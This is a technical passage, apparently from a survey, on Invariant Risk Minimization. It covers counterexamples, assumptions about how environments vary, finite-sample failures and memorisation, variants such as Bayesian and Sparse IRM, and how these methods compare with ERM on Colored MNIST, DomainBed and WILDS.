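The classifier on top uses ERM's weights for the spurious features and the best stable weights for z_c. The resulting predictor is the best stable predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

For a radius of √(εd_s), with ε greater than 1, the fraction of training inputs outside the balls is at most

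exp(−d_s·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, the radius is 14.1 and the fraction is below four in a million. Only inputs in this fraction contribute to the gradient penalty, which shrinks with the square of the fraction, while any reduction in risk from using ERM on them shrinks only in proportion to it. For a fixed λ and enough spurious features, the constructed predictor can therefore have a lower objective than the stable one. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that it would take exponentially many samples to tell the two apart.

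Suppose there are two training environments, with means μ₁ and μ₂ that are orthogonal and have length 20. A new environment has mean −(μ₁ + μ₂) and variance 1. Its mean is 20 from the centre of the nearest ball, so the ball's edge is 5.9 standard deviations away. Fewer than one in a hundred million of its inputs fall inside any ball. On all other inputs, the predictor is the same as the ERM predictor, and it gets almost every label wrong unless the stable features are strong enough to outweigh the reversed spurious ones.

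Not every reversal has this effect. If the new environment had mean −μ₁, its inputs would fill the same two balls as the first training environment's, and the predictor would correctly ignore the spurious features.

Theorem 6.1 proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. To learn it, a network would have to locate the balls in the space of spurious features and switch rules at their edges, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to do this. Similar counterexamples can be constructed for most learning methods. In ordinary classification, for example, one can take a correct classifier and change its output wherever training inputs almost never occur, without noticeably changing the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to other objectives, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments. The theorem does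 rule out a guarantee based only on a low value of the penalised objective.

The argument also depends on new environments barely overlapping with the training ones. Kamath and colleagues observe that this small overlap allows the representation to memorise the training environments. In the two-bit problem, the representation cannot memorise them because every environment contains the same four inputs, and only their frequencies change.

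Environments can share all their inputs and still differ greatly in how those inputs relate to the label. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, for example, exact IRM does far better than ERM once the colour's correlation with the label reverses. This weakens Rosenfeld and colleagues' conclusion that IRM offers no fundamental improvement when new environments resemble the training ones, because they reason that ERM already performs well in such environments.

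### Environments that vary smoothly

No theorem can cover arbitrary new environments, so a theorem has to assume something about how they relate to the training ones. Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter θ, which may be one or more numbers, and ask how the probabilities must depend on θ.

Continuity is not enough. In their Proposition 7, θ runs from 0 to 1 and determines the flip rates of the two-bit environments:

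| θ | Digit's flip rate α | Colour's flip rate β |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/4 | 0.1 | 6θ/5 |
| Above 1/4 | (6θ − 1)/5 | 0.3 |

The flip rates vary continuously with θ. If the training environments are all those with θ below 1/4, the digit is equally reliable in each, so 0.8x₁ is invariant over infinitely many environments. Above 1/4, the colour's reliability stops changing and the digit's starts to change, so 0.8x₁ is no longer invariant, but this can't be detected from the training data.

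Proposition 8 excludes such changes of direction by requiring the probabilities to be analytic functions of θ. Analytic functions include polynomials, exponentials and sines. Their behaviour on any small region determines them everywhere, so they cannot be constant on one region and vary on another. If the inputs and labels also have finitely many possible values, almost every choice of two training environments is enough for exact IRM, because any predictor that is invariant over those two is invariant over the whole family.

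The proof considers one group of inputs at a time. The average label in a group is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. If this average varies with θ, it is the same in two randomly chosen environments with probability zero. A finite set of inputs has finitely many groups, so the probability that any of these varying averages matches across the two environments is also zero.

This step fails for linear IRM, which checks predictors instead of groups. Each predictor passes falsely only for exceptional choices of environments, but there are infinitely many predictors, so their exceptions can together cover every choice. Kamath and colleagues therefore prove their result for linear IRM only when the training environments fill a set of positive measure, such as an interval of θ, which no finite number of environments can do.

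Finitely many environments can still be enough in particular families. Suppose that θ is a single number and the probabilities are polynomials in θ of degree at most k. For any fixed predictor, the derivative that linear IRM checks is then also a polynomial in θ of degree at most k. A nonzero polynomial of this kind has at most k zeros, so a predictor that passes in k + 1 different environments passes in all of them. The two-bit family has k = 1, so two environments determine which predictors pass in the whole family. The three-valued example, where exact IRM chose the wrong feature, has k = 3 and needs at most four environments.

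These results establish when the set of passing predictors stops shrinking, but the predictors left in it need not be good. In the two-bit family, for example, f₁ passes in every environment but still relies on colour.

The guarantee for exact IRM also does not automatically extend to continuous inputs, which have infinitely many groups. Kamath and colleagues prove a version for infinite input spaces (Proposition 12), but it requires a set of environments of positive measure, even for exact IRM. They do not know whether a finite number could suffice in general. Two environments are not always enough, because in the Gaussian model with two or more spurious features, almost any two allow a misleading predictor. This happens even though the model's probabilities depend analytically on the means and variances.

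### Using more information from each environment

Far fewer environments can be enough if the method compares more than the conditional average of the label across environments. In the Gaussian model, the stable features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, which is a stronger condition than IRM requires. Several later methods use this condition directly.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two of them. The first, ISR-Mean, works as follows:

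1. In each environment, average the inputs that have label 1.
2. Find the directions in which these averages do not differ between environments.
3. Keep only those directions and train an ordinary linear classifier on the pooled data.

The averages differ between environments only because of the spurious features. With d_s + 1 environments in general position, these differences cover every spurious direction, so any direction along which the averages do not vary must be stable. In the earlier example with one spurious feature, where IRM favoured 1.207z_c + 0.5z_s, the two averages are (1, 1) and (1, 2). They differ only in the second coordinate, so ISR-Mean keeps z_c and succeeds with the same two environments. It also avoids IRM's non-convex optimisation, because it finds the directions with a standard matrix calculation and then trains the classifier by solving a convex problem.

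The second method, ISR-Cov, compares covariances within a class and needs just two environments, however many spurious features there are. In the Gaussian model, the stable features contribute equally to the covariance in both environments. Subtracting one covariance matrix from the other therefore leaves only the difference due to the spurious features, provided their variance differs between environments. In the example, z_s has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, while z_c has variance 1 in both.

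More classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend ISR-Mean to k classes, each of which supplies its own set of averages, and prove that about d_s/k + 1 environments are enough. With d_s = 100 spurious features and k = 10 classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. Their regression version needs d_s + 1.

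ISR-Cov's result relies on all the spurious features in an environment having the same variance. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, study a less regular model, in which each environment's spurious covariance is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one. Each round of their method takes a small group of unused environments, finds the largest set of directions along which the class covariances match, and discards the other directions. A spurious direction may match by chance in one group but is unlikely to match again in the next. Because each round removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious dimensions, the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with d_s.

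IRM still fails despite the extra randomness. Chen and colleagues prove that with d_s environments or fewer and linearly independent means, some purely spurious feature has the same best classifier in every training environment. They also show that ERM can do worse than guessing when the spurious correlations reverse. They mention a method that needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but call it "extremely brittle" because it depends on the exact form of the model.

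All these methods rely on the stable features having the same distribution within each class, which often fails even when IRM's assumption holds. Suppose one country has mostly brown cows and another mostly black and white ones. A cow's appearance determines its label the same way in both countries, so a representation that keeps the whole animal satisfies IRM's constraint. But the distribution of coat colors among cows differs between the countries, so a method that matches distributions within classes would discard the coat as if it were background. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for inputs with finitely many values and noisy binary labels. If only the frequencies of the inputs change between environments, the full input is an invariant representation, yet for almost all choices of frequencies, matching within classes rules out every informative representation.

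## What finite samples do to the constraint

Most of the results so far assume exact knowledge of the probabilities in each training environment. A real training set holds only a finite sample from each, and the effect on IRM's constraint depends on the kind of data. When the same few inputs recur, as in the two-bit environments, chance differences between samples can make every useful predictor violate the constraint. But a large network can satisfy it whatever features it uses if every input is different, as with photographs, because the network can memorise the labels.

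### Small errors that leave only the zero predictor

Kamath and colleagues show that the exact constraint is fragile, using three two-bit environments. With the true flip rates, both exact and linear IRM yield 0.5x₁, which does not depend on the colour. They then change the rates slightly to imitate a finite sample.

| Environment | True α (digit) | True β (colour) | Perturbed α | Perturbed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
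| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.251 | 0.302 |

These errors are small. The standard error of a flip rate of 0.25 estimated from n examples is √(0.25 × 0.75/n), which is 0.005 when n is 7,500. Yet linear IRM returns the zero predictor on the perturbed environments.

Exact IRM does no better, because the average label among inputs with x₁ = 1 now varies across environments (0.51, 0.49 and 0.498), so the digit no longer counts as invariant. In a real sample, the overall average label would also differ slightly between environments, so even a constant predictor would fail and exact IRM would have no solution. Linear IRM always has a solution, because the zero predictor passes the scalar check on any data.

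One can explain the collapse by counting equations. For an odd predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each environment supplies the same equation as before,

w₁² + w₂² + 2abw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bw₂,

where a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. That makes three equations for two unknown weights. With the true rates, a is the same everywhere and any two of the equations imply the third. The perturbation destroys this coincidence. The first two perturbed equations still have a nonzero solution, about 0.397x₁ − 0.081x₂, which is already some way from 0.5x₁. In the third environment its derivative is −0.014 instead of zero, so it fails.

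Allowing predictors that are not odd adds no nonzero solutions, although these predictors have four unknowns and there are only three perturbed equations. For the general form c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + d·x₁x₂, the three equations together require (w₁ − w₂)² + (c − d)² ≈ −0.49[(w₁ + w₂)² + (c + d)²]. Neither sum of squares can be negative, so both are zero, which makes all four coefficients zero.

### How large λ can be

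IRMv1 penalises small violations of the constraint instead of forbidding them, so it can tolerate this noise. The table gives the weights on x₁ and x₂ that minimise its objective among odd predictors.

| λ | True rates | Perturbed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.35 and 0.49 | 0.35 and 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.53 and 0.20 | 0.53 and 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 and 0.03 | 0.50 and 0.01 |
| ∞ (linear IRM) | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

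In the perturbed environments, 0.5x₁ has a total penalty of 0.000051 before multiplication by λ, and its total risk is 0.374 lower than the zero predictor's. At λ = 1,000 the penalty adds only 0.05, so 0.5x₁ still has the lower objective. Above about λ = 7,300, the zero predictor does. Small adjustments to the weights delay the switch, but among odd predictors it still happens near λ = 9,700. Kamath and colleagues plot the same behaviour, with the solutions for the true and perturbed rates staying close until the perturbed one abruptly drops to zero.

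For a fixed sample, increasing λ without limit ruins the solution. If λ stays fixed while the sample grows, we get IRMv1's solution for the true rates, which still puts some weight on colour. Kamath and colleagues therefore suggest letting λ grow with the sample at an appropriate rate. They do not prove that this works or say what the rate is, but a short calculation gives some idea of the rate.

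### The estimated penalty is too large

In one environment, example i contributes gᵢ = (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·f(xᵢ) to the derivative that IRMv1 penalises. The plug-in estimate of the penalty is ĝ², where ĝ is the average of gᵢ over n examples. This estimate is too large on average by the variance of ĝ, which is s²/n, where s² is the variance of a single gᵢ. This is why the training loop uses two minibatches.

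For 0.5x₁ at α = 0.25, the true derivative is zero. An example contributes −0.25 if the digit matches the label and 0.75 if it does not, so s² is 0.1875. Over three environments with n examples each, the expected penalty is 0.5625/n. The zero predictor's penalty is exactly zero because every example contributes zero. Its total risk is 0.375 higher, so 0.5x₁ has the higher expected objective once λ passes two thirds of n, or 5,000 when n is 7,500. In this comparison, λ can safely grow like √n but not faster than n. A general result would have to cover every predictor the model can represent.

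Using two minibatches removes the excess for a fixed predictor, but not the noise. If one splits n examples into halves and the true derivative is zero, the product of the two estimates has a standard deviation of 2s²/n, twice the excess that splitting removes. The two minibatches must also have no examples in common. If one draws them independently from a stored data set, some examples can appear in both, and the product averages to ĝ² for that data set, which includes the excess.

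A more serious limitation is that training fits the predictor to the same examples used to estimate the penalty, so the predictor is not fixed. If a network fits every label, gᵢ = 0 for every example, and the estimated penalty is zero however the examples are divided into minibatches, even when the true derivative is not zero.

### Memorised labels make the penalty vanish

With squared loss, the argument takes two lines. Suppose f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example. Then the training risk is zero in every environment, and so is

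ĝ = (1/n)·Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·f(xᵢ).

IRMv1's objective with the plug-in penalty cannot be negative, and f brings it to zero, so f minimises it at every value of λ. Any predictor that brings the objective to zero must fit every label. IRMv1 and ERM therefore have the same solutions, including those that rely on spurious features.

The penalty can shrink without a perfect fit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ĝ² is at most twice the training risk times the average of f². *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a similar bound and concludes that a spurious representation with low enough training loss can pass a relaxed version of the constraint. Under logistic loss, no finite output reaches zero loss, but confident correct predictions bring the derivative close to zero. If the label times the output is 10, the example's contribution to the derivative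 has magnitude 0.00045.

A stricter constraint on the classifier does not help either. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that any model with zero training loss also solves exact IRM, since no classifier can achieve a loss below zero in any environment. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the same problem in terms of representations. If φ(X) nearly equals the label, its relation to the label is automatically the same in every environment. A network can also satisfy the constraint by learning features whose values never overlap between environments.

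A linear model can also do this if it has enough features. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) considers stable, spurious and pure-noise features. If these outnumber the training examples, some set of weights fits all the labels. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, the model can fit every label without using any stable features. More varied environments do not prevent this unless they bring enough extra examples.

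The two-bit environments escape because the same input appears with both labels, so no predictor can fit them all.

### What happens during training

Lin and colleagues trained three-layer networks on Colored MNIST by ERM and recorded an invariance penalty, without using it in training, to watch it disappear. The penalty came from REx, a relative of IRM that penalises the variance of the risks across environments. They also estimated the share of test predictions that were vulnerable to a change of colour.

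Both measures rose early, as the networks learned the colour. The second measure then fell somewhat as they learned the digit, but levelled off at 60–70%, while the penalty kept falling to almost zero as the networks memorised the training labels. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with less data. Even when the networks were trained with the penalties, using IRMv1, REx or a third method, 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour after the penalty had vanished.

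The same paper reports test accuracy on Colored MNIST as the training set shrinks. The colour-free network in the last column was trained with ERM on data without the spurious feature.

| Training examples | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | Bayesian IRM (%) | Colour-free network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 67.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| 20,000 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 18.2 | 35.6 | 66.4 | 67.0 |
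| 5,000 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

With a tenth of the data, IRMv1 loses most of its advantage over ERM, while the colour-free network loses only about eight points.

Lin and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to overfitting, but memorisation cannot explain all of their results. In their linear regression with four inputs, IRMv1's mean squared error in the test environment rose from 2.15 with 5,000 examples to 13.75 with 500. A model with four weights and an intercept cannot memorise 500 noisy labels, so noise in the estimated penalty is the more likely cause of the increase.

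IRMv1's accuracy also depends on network width. With 50,000 examples, Zhou and colleagues found that it rose from 59.8% to 68.5% as the hidden layers grew from 64 units to 160, then fell to 60.2% at 640. ERM and the colour-free network did not show this decline. So a network can be too small to train well with IRMv1 or large enough to get round the penalty.

### Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM

Ordinary regularisation recovers some of the lost test accuracy. With 10,000 examples and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy in training and 21.8% in testing. The best combination of weight decay and early stopping that Lin and colleagues tried raised test accuracy to 50.7%, about the level of random guessing. Stronger weight decay only stopped the network from learning.

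Their remedy, Bayesian IRM, changes what the penalty measures. It estimates a posterior distribution over the final layer's weights instead of checking a single classifier. The posterior describes how plausible different weights are, given the data and a prior assumption. Bayesian IRM estimates one posterior for each environment and one for the pooled data, and the penalty is how much better an environment's own posterior predicts its labels than the pooled posterior does. When data are scarce, the posteriors stay wide, so small chance differences between environments count for less.

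Several approximations reduce the method's computation. It treats each distribution as a set of independent Gaussians and computes each environment's distribution from the pooled one with a single gradient step. It also uses the same random numbers to sample from both, which cancels much of the sampling noise. Training took about 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and 1.1 times as long with ResNet-18, a standard image network.

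Lin and colleagues prove that Bayesian IRM's penalty tends to zero as the sample grows if the features contain nothing spurious. They do not prove the useful converse, that a small penalty on a finite sample implies features free of spurious information. A feature extractor that had memorised every label could still leave little difference between the distributions. The evidence that Bayesian IRM avoids this in practice is experimental, and *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* points out that good test accuracy does not establish how invariant a method's features are.

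Zhou and colleagues instead restrict the network's capacity. Sparse IRM learns the feature extractor's weights together with a binary mask that keeps at most K of them active. The idea is that a small enough subnetwork has no room for all the spurious and random features it would need to fit the labels, so it does best by using the stable ones.

The restriction applies throughout training because if a dense network has already fitted the labels with spurious features, pruning it afterwards may permanently discard the stable ones. On images of objects against coloured backgrounds, a method that prunes after training reached 58.4% with ResNet-18, below plain IRMv1's 72.5%. Sparse IRM reached 87.4%, close to the 87.9% of a network trained without the spurious background.

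On Colored MNIST, Sparse IRM's test accuracy rose with network width, from 63.5% at 64 units to 73.6% at 640. ERM with the same kind of mask never got above 24%, so sparsity alone does not explain the result. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second network to guess the colour from the learned features. It was right 89% of the time with IRMv1's features, but with Sparse IRM's it was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. This is more direct evidence than test accuracy that Sparse IRM had discarded the colour.

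Zhou and colleagues stated that, in a linear model with K set to the number of stable features, a sample size logarithmic in the total number of features is enough to find the stable ones. Du and Banerjee (2025) report in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* that the proof confuses sample averages with true expectations. Their corrected sample size is still logarithmic in the total number of features, but it also grows polynomially with the number of stable ones.

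Du and Banerjee note a second mismatch. The theorem is about selecting features, whereas Sparse IRM prunes weights inside the network and leaves the final layer dense. They make the final layer sparse instead, so the method can be applied to a pretrained network. One of their algorithms is iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step, keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. It avoids searching every subset of features and is guaranteed to recover the stable ones. However, the analysis assumes that the network's features already separate into stable, spurious and random ones. If one feature mixes the digit with the colour, selection cannot separate them.

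Applied work has also tried starting with a smaller network. *RELand* (2023), a system for estimating landmine risk, adapts a network for tabular data by removing shared layers and learning one feature mask instead of several, so that the network has less capacity to overfit when trained with IRM.

### What approximate IRM can guarantee

The natural response to noisy constraints is to allow some slack. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* analyses minimising training risk over predictors whose average squared derivative across environments is at most ε. This penalty squares an expectation and is therefore not a simple average over examples, so the paper constructs a new estimator to which standard probability bounds apply.

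Its basic result makes few assumptions about the data. For a finite set H of candidate predictors with bounded losses and derivatives, it shows that with enough examples, solving the approximate problem on the sample gives nearly the same answer as solving it on the true distributions. The required number of examples grows as 1/κ², where κ is the smallest distance between any candidate's penalty and the limit ε. In a large set, some candidate's penalty will usually be close to ε, which makes this number very large. The result is about linear IRM with slack, so it would also hold where linear IRM prefers a predictor that uses colour.

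The paper needs assumptions about how environments differ to draw conclusions about new ones. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but E[Y | X] does not. If H contains E[Y | X], both ERM and approximate IRM approach it, and for large H they need almost the same number of examples, so neither is clearly better.

The methods separate when a feature is an effect of the label (an anti-causal feature) or shares a hidden cause with it (confounding). ERM then keeps using that feature however much data it has. For linear models, approximate IRM with slack ε/2 returns a predictor within √ε of the stable one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the total number of examples exceeds

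(16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2|H|/δ),

where L′ bounds the contribution of one example to the derivative. If L′ = 1, H has a million members and δ = 0.05, getting within 0.1 of the stable predictor takes about 2.8 million examples by this formula. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many. These are sufficient numbers and may be far from necessary.

The guarantee assumes the linear model used in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, with fixed-variance noise and a stronger, numerical form of general position. H must also contain the stable predictor and no member too close to zero.

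In a version for polynomial relationships of degree p, the number of environments needed grows like the number of inputs to the power p. Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found an error in an earlier version of the linear proof; the corrected proof keeps the paper's main conclusions.

These assumptions exclude all the failures described so far. The perturbed two-bit example ends at the zero predictor, which H is not allowed to contain, and the slack allows for sampling noise. They exclude the main two-bit example, with its misleading predictor f₁, for the same reasons as in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem.

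The sample size also cannot satisfy the formula if H can memorise the training labels. To fit every possible set of binary labels on n inputs, H must have at least 2ⁿ members, so log|H| is at least 0.69n. The constraint excludes predictors only if ε is below L′², which makes the factor 16L′⁴/ε² greater than 16. The formula would then require n to be greater than 11n, which is impossible. The paper extends its results to infinite sets of predictors by replacing |H| with another measure of complexity, but such a bound is still of little use for a network that can fit arbitrary labels.

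The paper's experiments used a network and a penalty like IRMv1's, so they fall outside the theorems, but their results follow the same pattern. In the covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST, the digit determines the label and the selection of examples creates the link with colour. In the confounded version, colour depends on whether the label was corrupted. The anti-causal version is the original task. The table gives test error.

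| Training examples | Covariate shift: ERM and IRM (%) | Confounded: ERM and IRM (%) | Anti-causal: ERM and IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 and 42.8 | 65.2 and 65.6 | 78.0 and 77.1 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 and 14.8 | 66.9 and 59.3 | 74.7 and 60.4 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 and 9.6 | 67.6 and 44.9 | 72.0 and 32.8 |

On the anti-causal task, more data barely helps ERM, and IRM needs tens of thousands of examples before it does better than guessing. On the confounded task, IRM does better than ERM but is only five points better than guessing.

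### Slack when the environments are similar

When the training environments resemble each other, even a little slack in the constraint can admit the ERM predictor. In the main two-bit example, ERM's derivatives are only about ±0.0013. Any ε above 0.0000017 therefore admits the ERM predictor, and approximate IRM returns it. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* describes the same problem, in which the penalty can stay small across similar training environments and become large in a different one.

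Reducing ε that far requires a great deal of data. The standard error of ERM's derivative in the first environment falls to 0.0013 only at about 65,000 examples, and even then the violation is no larger than typical noise. If ε were that small, linear IRM would select f₁, which relies on colour more than ERM does.

Kamath and colleagues propose relaxing exact IRM instead, by requiring the classifier's risk in each environment to be within ε of the lowest risk that any function of the features could achieve. This would tolerate sampling noise and keep the nonlinear check that excludes f₁ when ε is small enough. They leave open how to implement it in practice. The relaxed condition would not stop memorisation, since a model with zero training loss satisfies it for every ε.

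### A recent bound for small samples

*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) gives guarantees for a different method, ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the predictor. The guarantees cover the average risk over new environments rather than the worst, and they do not address whether the predictor is invariant.

The bound adds two terms to the training risk. The first shrinks with more data and stronger regularisation. The second measures how far the new environments' distributions are from the training ones, and training cannot reduce it. For the training and test environments of two-bit Colored MNIST, the second term is 1.6 times the largest possible loss, so the bound is weaker than the trivial one.

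The term for sampling error is also too small as stated. Suppose there are ten environments with 100 examples each, and every loss is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Zheng's formula implies that the true risk exceeds the training risk by more than 0.004 at most 5% of the time, but the actual rate is about 40%. The proof rescales the error by the number of examples without rescaling the constant that limits how much the average can change.

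## IRMv1 against ERM in experiments

How IRMv1 compares with ERM in experiments depends heavily on how researchers choose the hyperparameters, especially the penalty weight λ. They cannot choose λ by minimising the training objective, because λ = 0 always gives the lowest value. Accuracy in the training environments is also a poor guide, because using a spurious feature raises it.

### Choosing the model

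According to Kamath and colleagues, the original Colored MNIST experiment used arbitrary settings for ERM but chose those for IRMv1 by random search, keeping the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. This favours IRMv1, because colour is misleading in the test environment, so settings that leave the network relying on colour give low accuracy there and are rejected.

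Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe three ways to choose a model. Both had co-written the IRM paper.

- **Training-environment validation.** Set aside some data from every training environment and keep the model with the highest accuracy on all of it together.
- **Leave-one-environment-out.** Train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each. Keep the settings with the highest average and retrain on all the environments.
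- **Test-environment validation.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods.

On the original Colored MNIST, the choice of rule can determine the result. The next table gives the score under each rule for a classifier that uses only the colour and for one that uses only the digit, assuming each identifies its feature perfectly.

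| Selection rule | Follows colour (%) | Follows digit (%) | Rule prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 85 | 75 | colour |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 85 | 75 | colour |
| Test-environment validation | 10 | 75 | digit |
| Lowest accuracy over all three environments (2019) | 10 | 75 | digit |

If some value of λ prevents IRMv1 from relying on colour, both selection rules that avoid test data will instead select a value that allows it. Leave-one-environment-out has a further problem when there are only two training environments, because each trial trains on just one, and IRMv1 cannot detect an unstable correlation from a single environment.

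Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for generalising to new environments is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. IRM does not come with such a rule, and any selection rule assumes something about how new environments relate to the training ones.

### Coloured digits at the predicted failure rates

Kamath and colleagues reported the whole spread of results, which reduced the influence of selection. They trained each method 100 times, with random training splits and with settings drawn at random from the same ranges as the 2019 study. Each run took 501 full-batch steps. For IRMv1, λ stayed at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then jumped to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000.

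With the original flip rates and squared loss, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but a slightly higher one than the best invariant predictor. Selecting a model without test data removed the benefit. The IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective, computed at λ = 1,000,000, had a notably higher test loss than the zero predictor.

The next test used the flip rates from the main two-bit example, with β = 0.9 in the test environment. Linear IRM should do worse than ERM at these rates, but IRMv1 and ERM roughly tied. For both methods, the network selected by the method's own training objective did about as well as the zero predictor.

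Kamath and colleagues then varied the experiment in three ways:

- They swapped the roles of the features, making colour stable and the digit spurious.
- They built a "split" network, which reduces the greyscale digit to one number and the colour to another before combining them. This is closer to the two-bit model than the original network, which receives digit and colour mixed together.
- They replaced squared loss with logistic loss.

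IRMv1's disadvantage was clearest with squared loss, the split network and colour as the stable feature. It was generally harder to see with logistic loss, but again showed up more when colour was stable.

These results fit the theory better than they appear to from the tie alone. In the two-bit model, about a quarter of the random draws of λ fall between 100 and 1,000, where the test risk is at most about 0.024 higher than ERM's. Also, with 25,000 images per environment, as in the original experiment, the sampling noise in ERM's estimated derivative is larger than the derivative itself, so the penalty carries little information about which predictor satisfies the constraint.

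Misread digits may matter even more. The two-bit model assumes that the network always correctly identifies whether a digit is above or below 5. In the 2019 experiment, the greyscale network's test accuracy was 73% out of a possible 75%, which implies that it misread about 4% of digits. The rate was probably lower here, because the labels were less noisy. The next table shows the test-environment risk from the two-bit calculation when some digits are misread at random.

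| Digits misread (%) | Digit stable: ERM | Digit stable: linear IRM | Colour stable: ERM | Colour stable: linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.304 | 0.382 | 0.304 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.289 | 0.377 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.328 | 0.277 | 0.372 |

When the digit is the stable feature, linear IRM ties with ERM once the network misreads 2% of digits, and does better at 4%. Misreading makes the stable feature less reliable, which makes ERM rely more on colour but reduces colour's weight in linear IRM's solution. When colour is the stable feature, the network can read it perfectly, so linear IRM still does worse than ERM. These results match the pattern in the experiments, although the calculation ignores that a real network is also less confident about digits that are hard to read.

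The experiments therefore support the prediction that IRMv1 can perform worse than ERM, but mainly in the version built to resemble the theory. The predicted failure also occurs only under narrow conditions, since a small error in reading the stable feature can change which method performs better.

### DomainBed and WILDS

DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, was an early large test of IRM beyond Colored MNIST. It compared nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, on seven image datasets:

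- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, in which the environments are artificial.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which show the same kinds of object in different visual styles, such as photographs and drawings.
- VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.
- Terra Incognita, which uses wildlife pictures from different camera locations.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each environment in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm, applied all three selection rules, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art accuracy across all the datasets. On four of them, its average accuracy was higher than the best previously published result.

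| Dataset | Best earlier result (%) | ERM in DomainBed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Part of this improvement probably comes from using a larger network. DomainBed fine-tuned ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18. DomainBed also altered the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes, and converted 10% of them to greyscale. These changes can weaken a spurious feature even under ERM.

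DomainBed is a weak test of whether IRMv1 can remove a spurious feature, because most of its datasets do not clearly require removing one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not the true relationship between an image and its label. In that case the whole image is already an invariant representation, and IRM's constraint does not require discarding any of it.

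Even on Colored MNIST, holding out each of the three original environments in turn and averaging the test accuracies hides much of the effect. ERM follows the colour only when it trains on the two environments where colour usually matches the label, so only this case tests what IRM is designed to do. In the other two cases, the correlation between colour and label nearly or completely cancels in the pooled training data, and ERM follows the digit. If ERM recognised digits and colours perfectly, its accuracies would be 10%, 75% and 75%, an average of 53%.

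*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in real data, gave IRM little more support. It includes both image and language tasks, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarises it as finding that IRM had no consistent advantage over standard training. WILDS did not test IRM on an object-detection task because the method does not extend straightforwardly to detection. On that task, a method that gives more weight to the environments with the highest loss did worse than ERM.

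IRM's results also depend on how researchers divide the data into environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes work by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were existing genres of text, but it did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how often a known bias occurred.

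### Batch size and the choice of test environment

Some published differences between methods come from the training procedure. Zhang and colleagues found that most IRM studies had followed the original experiment in using the full training set of 50,000 images at every step. On Colored MNIST, switching to batches of 1,000 improved all seven IRM-type methods they tested and narrowed the spread between them from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. Small batches raised IRMv1's accuracy by 1.2 points, while three techniques designed to improve large-batch training raised it by at most 0.7.

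Zhang and colleagues also object that most IRM studies test in a single environment, because high accuracy in one very different environment does not prove invariance. On the original Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that relies entirely on colour, and predicts the opposite of the label associated with it in training, would be right 90% of the time in the test environment, compared with 75% for the best invariant predictor. Researchers who also choose settings by accuracy in that environment may favour models that rely slightly on colour in this way.

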